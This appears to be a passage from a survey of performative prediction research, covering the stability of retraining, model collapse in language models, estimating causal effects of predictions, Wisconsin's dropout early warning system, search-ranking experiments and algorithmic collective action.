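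This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns a single model that is best on its own data, because the models in a stable mixture need not be stable individually. Similarly, in game theory, no-regret play leads efficiently to coarse correlated equilibria, which are looser than Nash equilibria, while Nash equilibria are hard to find. Gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm for any convex loss with bounded gradients on a bounded set of models, so Farina and Perdomo's guarantee also covers the linear loss on which retraining failed. But the decision-maker has to deploy a mixture instead of one fixed model.

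### Stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model and instead assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video platform, for instance, watch time may depend partly on a video's quality and partly on the platform's own prediction. If f\* is the stable signal (here, quality) and f is the deployed predictor, the average outcome for given features is

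af\* + bf,

where a > 0 is the strength of the signal and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For each video, the best prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, which gives the update

f_(t+1) = (af\* + bf_t)/(1 + δ).

Deployment may also change how often each kind of video appears. This has no effect on the update as long as no kind disappears, because the model can fit each one separately. The update has the fixed point

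f_δ = af\*/(1 + δ − b),

and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point if |b| < 1 + δ, and a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength. Regularization usually serves to keep a model from overfitting, but here it keeps the feedback loop from running away.

If a = 1, b = 3 and δ = 5, and a video's quality alone would earn it 6 minutes of watch time, then retraining from a prediction of 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The predictions approach 2, one third of the 6 minutes, and the distance to that limit halves each round. Without the penalty, the predictions would be 6, 24, 78 and would keep rising.

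The limit has the same direction as the signal, so the platform ranks videos by quality if a and b are the same for every video. But the limit is not stable for the original squared error. At a prediction of 2, people watch for 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 minutes, so a platform that dropped the penalty and retrained would predict 12. The only stable prediction without the penalty is af\*/(1 − b), which is −3, or minus one half of the signal. This prediction is stable because 6 + 3 × (−3) = −3, but a negative watch time is impossible, and the model would rank the best videos last.

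A platform can nevertheless calculate the stable point after two rounds of retraining. In the example, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.5. The ratio of these changes is b/(1 + δ), so b = 0.5 × 6 = 3. Putting b back into the update gives af\* = 6, so the stable point is af\*/(1 − b) = −3. If b = 1, there is no stable point. The calculation assumes exact fits to the whole population. With samples, noise would affect both changes, and the ratio would become unreliable once the changes were small.

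If only the ranking matters, the platform can do without the penalty and rescale the predictor to length 1 after each fit. Let φ_t be the angle between the rescaled predictor and the signal, which also has length 1. For any b ≥ 0, and any start except the exact opposite of the signal, Hardt proves that

tan(φ_t/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))^t tan(φ_0/2).

With a = 1 and b = 3, the factor is ¾, so a predictor that starts at right angles to the signal is within 6.5 degrees of it after ten rounds. With stronger feedback, the predictor still converges, but more slowly.

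The ranking result is more fragile than the convergence result because it holds only if feedback is equally strong for all videos. With δ = 5, a video with a signal of 6 and no feedback ends up with a prediction of 1, while one with a signal of 4 and feedback of b = 3 ends up with 1.33. The worse video ranks higher because the platform's promotion affects it more. The two-step calculation still works for each video separately, so the platform could correct for this if it had enough data on each one.

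Hardt's model has affine feedback, as do some of the problems that are PPAD-hard, but it puts no bounds on the predictions. A stable point is therefore a solution to a system of linear equations, and a computer can find it quickly if the solution is unique. The hardness proof restricts the model to a bounded set, such as a box, where some parameters may end up at their limits. If predictions in the example must lie between 0 and 10 minutes, −3 is ruled out and the only stable prediction without a penalty is 10. With d parameters, each may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives up to 3^d combinations, each with different equations.

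If the signal or the feedback also drifts for reasons unrelated to the model, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining when the penalty is large enough, but the model may keep changing with the drift instead of settling.

### Language models trained on their own output

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models whose training data include text from earlier models. Human text provides the stable signal. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, retraining multiplies the model's error by λ each round. With 90% synthetic data, less than 10% of the initial error remains after 22 rounds. The error still approaches zero if the share of fresh text shrinks over time, provided the shares add up to infinity.

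Keeping all the old data makes convergence much slower. If every round adds the same amount of text, 10% of it human, to a pool that never shrinks, the error after t rounds falls only as t^(−0.1). Ignoring constants, reducing the error to a tenth of its initial size would take about ten billion rounds.

These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes. Other researchers have found that models trained this way can lose parts of the original distribution, a failure known as *model collapse*. The difference comes partly from sampling error, which Hardt's analysis of language models leaves out. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 words. If it is absent, a model that fits the sample exactly gives the word a probability of zero, and the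 word cannot return unless fresh text contains it.

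## Measuring performative effects and the power behind them

The convergence results take as given how strongly the data shift in response to a model's predictions. For a real system, somebody has to measure this, which is hard because a model usually calculates its predictions from features that also influence the outcome directly.

Suppose a student's exam result y depends on earlier marks x and on a published prediction ŷ, with y = x + 0.5ŷ, and the school's model predicts ŷ = 2x. Every result is then 2x. A researcher with these data cannot tell whether results depend only on earlier marks (y = 2x), only on the prediction (y = ŷ), or on both. The explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply different results if the school switches to a model that predicts ŷ = x. Results would be 2x if only marks matter, x if only the prediction matters, and 1.5x under the actual formula. Data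 on more students would not help, because any two students with the same marks also get the same prediction.

### Predicting from predictions

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study a simple method for this problem. They train a second model that takes both the features and the recorded predictions as inputs, then use it to forecast outcomes under a new prediction model. They assume that predictions change outcomes but not features, and that a prediction about one person does not affect another person's outcome.

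Let b be the strength of the prediction's effect, which is 0.5 in the example. A researcher who ignores the predictions and expects results to stay at 2x will have an extra squared error of b² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. Adding the predictions as an input can remove this error, but only if something makes it possible to distinguish their effect from that of the features.

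Randomness is the most direct way to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of earlier marks. If the school adds noise to its predictions, students with the same marks get different predictions, and those with a prediction one point higher do half a point better on average. Discrete predictions can also work. If the school publishes only "pass" or "fail", the prediction jumps at a cutoff while earlier marks rise smoothly, so any jump in results at the cutoff must come from the prediction. The effects can also be separated if the prediction function is more complex than the direct effect of marks. If ŷ = x² + x, results are 1.5x + 0.5x², and a researcher who knows that the direct effect of marks is linear can attribute the curve to the prediction.

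Each solution has limits. A lender cannot normally assign interest rates at random to find out how they affect repayment. The other two solutions rely on assumptions instead of randomness. If marks might themselves have a curved effect, the curve in the results no longer reveals b, and the data cannot show whether they do. A jump at a cutoff reveals the effect only for people near it, unless the effects of the features and the prediction simply add together.

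The three researchers tested the method on American census records with simulated performative effects. When the predictions were a deterministic linear function of the features, adding them as an input made forecasts for a new model worse. Under each of the three conditions, adding them made the forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new deployment. The simulated effects had the form the theory assumes, so the tests support the method only where its assumptions hold. The method also requires recorded predictions, which few public datasets include.

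*Causal Inference Out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) uses changes over time, rather than randomized predictions, to estimate how much a platform's recommendations affect later consumption. It models the platform as a controller that keeps adjusting its recommendations to what people consume. If consumption also fluctuates for outside reasons and the platform responds strongly enough, those fluctuations can be used to estimate the effect.

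### Early warnings in Wisconsin

The group's largest study of a public prediction system uses the jump at a cutoff. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income, to estimate how likely each middle-school student was to finish high school on time. It labelled students as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation outcomes were known.

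The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. Given one random student who graduated on time and one who did not, the system gave the graduate the better score about 80% of the time. But among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first.

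Accuracy does not show whether the warnings helped. A warning that works should make its own prediction false, because the label prompts tutoring or counselling and the student then graduates. If such help had raised the high-risk group's graduation rate to 90%, the system would have succeeded, but its predictions would have looked inaccurate.

To estimate the effect, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoffs. The system labelled a student high risk if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. Students within 0.01 of that cutoff were similar in attendance, race and family income, so the label was the main difference between the two sides. Among 1,888 such students, changing the label from moderate to high raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Changing it from low to moderate raised the rate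 by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

These results are compatible with either no effect or a large one. Five points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says the system showed no effect, which is a stronger claim than the study makes. The comparison also measures only the label's effect near a cutoff. If schools gave the same help to moderate-risk and high-risk students, the comparison would show no difference even if the help worked.

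Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions. Adding the system's scores and labels to the students' features did not improve a model's predictions of graduation. This is weak evidence of no effect. In any given year the scores were a deterministic function of the features, so the test relied on the slight differences between the models the state trained each year.

One possible reason for a small effect is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. About two thirds of districts looked at them at least once a year, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received.

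The researchers also examined whether schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Each model ranked students by risk. Among the 11% ranked most at risk, 61% of those chosen by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the second. If help adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. This conclusion depends on the help working equally well in both groups, and the second model overlooks struggling students in good schools.

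This finding led the department to study when allocating scarce help requires accurate prediction. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, one theoretical result is that accuracy is necessary only when inequality in the population is low and the budget is high. Inequality is high in Wisconsin, with five of more than 500 high schools accounting for 10% of the state's dropouts.

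### Performative power

A warning to a school and a recommendation from a large platform may be equally accurate but differ greatly in how many people they affect. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power* (2022), define a measure of a firm's ability to change its participants' data. Let z(u) be participant u's current data, z_f(u) the data that u would have if the firm took action f, and n the number of participants. Performative power is

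P = sup_f (1/n) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where sup_f means the largest value over all the actions under consideration, and dist is a chosen measure of distance.

Suppose a video platform is considering two changes. The first would raise watch time by 10 minutes for half its viewers and lower it by 10 minutes for the rest, and the second would raise it by 6 minutes for everyone. The first would leave total watch time the same, but it would change each viewer's watch time by 10 minutes, more than the second would, so P is 10. An investigator can apply the definition without determining prices or market boundaries, which are hard to establish for platforms that serve several groups at once. But the investigator must choose the actions, the participants and how to measure distance, and different choices give different answers.

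Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that best fits the data from some earlier deployment. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP,

where L_z again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If P is zero, ordinary learning already achieves the lowest performative risk. This is like a firm in a competitive market that has to accept the going price. The reverse does not follow, because a powerful firm may have little to gain from steering if its loss hardly depends on the changes it can cause.

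The paper adds competition between firms to strategic classification. A monopolist has the most power, because people will spend up to the full value of acceptance to satisfy its rule. Outside options reduce that power, and the ability to set a different rule for each person increases it. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero. In the example of the unread books, two identical schools competing for families would each lower its requirements to attract them, until neither could make anyone buy a book. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, and the model assumes that participants are perfectly rational, an assumption the same three researchers had criticized a year earlier.

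P is the largest effect that any possible action would have, so measuring it exactly would require knowing the effect of every action, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound. For a platform that ranks content, a convenient action to measure is swapping the top two items. If this lowers the first item's chance of a click by 19 percentage points on average, the platform's power over clicks on that item is at least 0.19. The bound requires that the platform could make the swap for everyone and that one person's clicks do not affect another's.

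### Rearranging search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect on Google and Bing without access to either company's systems. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which hid each results page as it loaded, randomly chose an arrangement, and displayed the page about 40 milliseconds later. It could reorder or hide items but not add any. The extension left some pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the top three ordinary results, hid the advertisements and the box of shopping offers, or did both. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites visited.

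The 85 participants used the extension in their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google. Moving the first result to second place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a 44% reduction. Moving it to third place reduced its share by more than half. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

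Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Each order was therefore close to performatively stable, and a search engine that ranked results by their clicks would tend to keep the order it started with. Google's order was not arbitrary, however, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

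The researchers also wanted to know what happens when a search engine demotes a result and displays its own offers above it. In the *Google Shopping* case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for doing this to rival price-comparison services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The extension could not add a shopping box, so the researchers compared pages that had one with pages on which they had hidden it. For searches on which Google normally displays a box, the first result lost the following shares of its clicks:

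| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add a shopping box and advertisements | 44% |
| Move the result to second place and add a shopping box | 53% |
| Move the result to second place and add both | 66% |

Such searches made up only 3.2% of the events, so these figures are based on fewer than 2,000 events across all the arrangements. The participants, whom the researchers recruited personally, do not represent search users in general. The Bing results, from about 600 searches, suggest an even larger effect of position but are much less precise.

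Losing 66% of clicks from one search page is not the same as losing 66% of all visitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a calculation from the search study that estimates how much of a competitor's traffic Google could redirect:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | 0.8 | Assumed, close to a reported maximum of 82% for comparison services |
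| Share of those that arrive while the site is one of the top two results | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Reduction to allow for a smaller effect in second place | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Share of clicks that the first result loses | 0.66 | Measured |

The product is 0.296, or about 30% of the site's traffic. (The survey dates the 82% figure to 2012. The search study dates it to 2022, which must be wrong because the figure comes from the Commission's 2017 decision.) The survey attributes the 66% loss to demotion alone, but that loss also includes the effect of advertisements and shopping boxes. Replacing it with the 44% loss measured for moving a result down one place would give about 20%. Because the 30% depends on three assumed factors, it is better read as an illustration of how an investigator could combine an experiment with traffic data than as the conservative lower bound that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner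 call it.

### When participants steer the firm

A firm that learns from its participants' data also gives them a way to influence its predictions. Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that makes up a share s of the population. Its members add an agreed signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and attach the label they want the firm to associate with it. If a fraction ξ of ordinary data already carries the signal, the probability that the firm later gives the desired label to a data point with the signal is at least

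1 − ((1 − s)/s)ξ.

With s = 1% and ξ = 0.01%, the guarantee is about 99%. The group is small, but among data points with the signal, its members outnumber everyone else by about 100 to 1, so a firm that predicts accurately has to learn the association. The signal must be rare, because if 1% of ordinary data carried it, the guarantee would fall to 1%.

The bound assumes that the firm learns the best possible predictor from the full distribution, and that members can change both their features and their labels in the training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that weaker versions of the bound hold if the firm learns imperfectly or members cannot change labels. The bound does not cover a firm that notices the signal and removes those data points.

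Joachim Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who try to promote a little-known artist by choosing where to insert a song in their playlists. In tests on a music recommender, even a very small group of fans could greatly increase how often the system recommended the song. The tests were offline, so they do not show how a streaming service or its listeners would respond.

The group gains from changing a prediction only if the change affects an outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner model a seller's revenue as a baseline, plus an additional b if the platform promotes the offering, where b is again the strength of performativity. If the signal does not affect the baseline, the group earns at least b times its probability of success beyond the baseline. With b = €100 and a 99% chance of success, the group earns at least €99 more per offering.

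This compares the group's revenue with what it would earn if the platform promoted no one. If the platform would have promoted 30% of the members anyway, the gain from acting together is about €69. The model also keeps b fixed, although promotion may be worth less if many sellers get it.

### What the formalism leaves out

The search study borrows its title from a book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that financial theory is an engine that shapes markets, not a camera that records them. In his best-known case, traders' use of a formula for pricing options moved market prices closer to those the formula gave. The market changed because traders applied a theory, not because of a particular forecast. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a *looping effect*, in which classifying people changes them, which in turn changes the classification.

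Hardt and Mendler-Dünner concede that their framework does not adequately capture either phenomenon. A distribution map describes how people's data change within a fixed set of features and outcomes. Suppose teachers in Wisconsin came to see "high-risk student" as a type of person, and students began to see themselves that way. The map could represent a fall in graduation rates but not the change in what the label meant.

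The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen defines performativity as any change in how well a scientific representation fits its target that results from publishing it, and he treats looping as a special case. In *Performative Power in Science*, he argues that the danger is influence out of proportion to the quality of the science behind it, rather than performativity itself. He proposes breaking up such concentrations of influence, even if this leads to more performative effects overall. In the market model of Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, competition between identical firms removes their power to cause performative effects.

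In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) object to the search for stable models. They draw on years of applied work in government, where a model, the officials who use it and the people it describes keep changing one another. For example, a clinic that uses predictions to decide which HIV patients to contact will train its next model on patients whose histories include that contact. De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking", and that an institution should judge a model by whether it improves on current practice.

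The objection is strongest against results that assume the same model always produces the same data. It is also consistent with the field's own finding that the only stable model can be the worst one available. But it is less fair to the empirical work. The Wisconsin study tested whether the warnings helped students graduate rather than looking for an equilibrium, and De Unánue and Sobrino recommend this kind of test.
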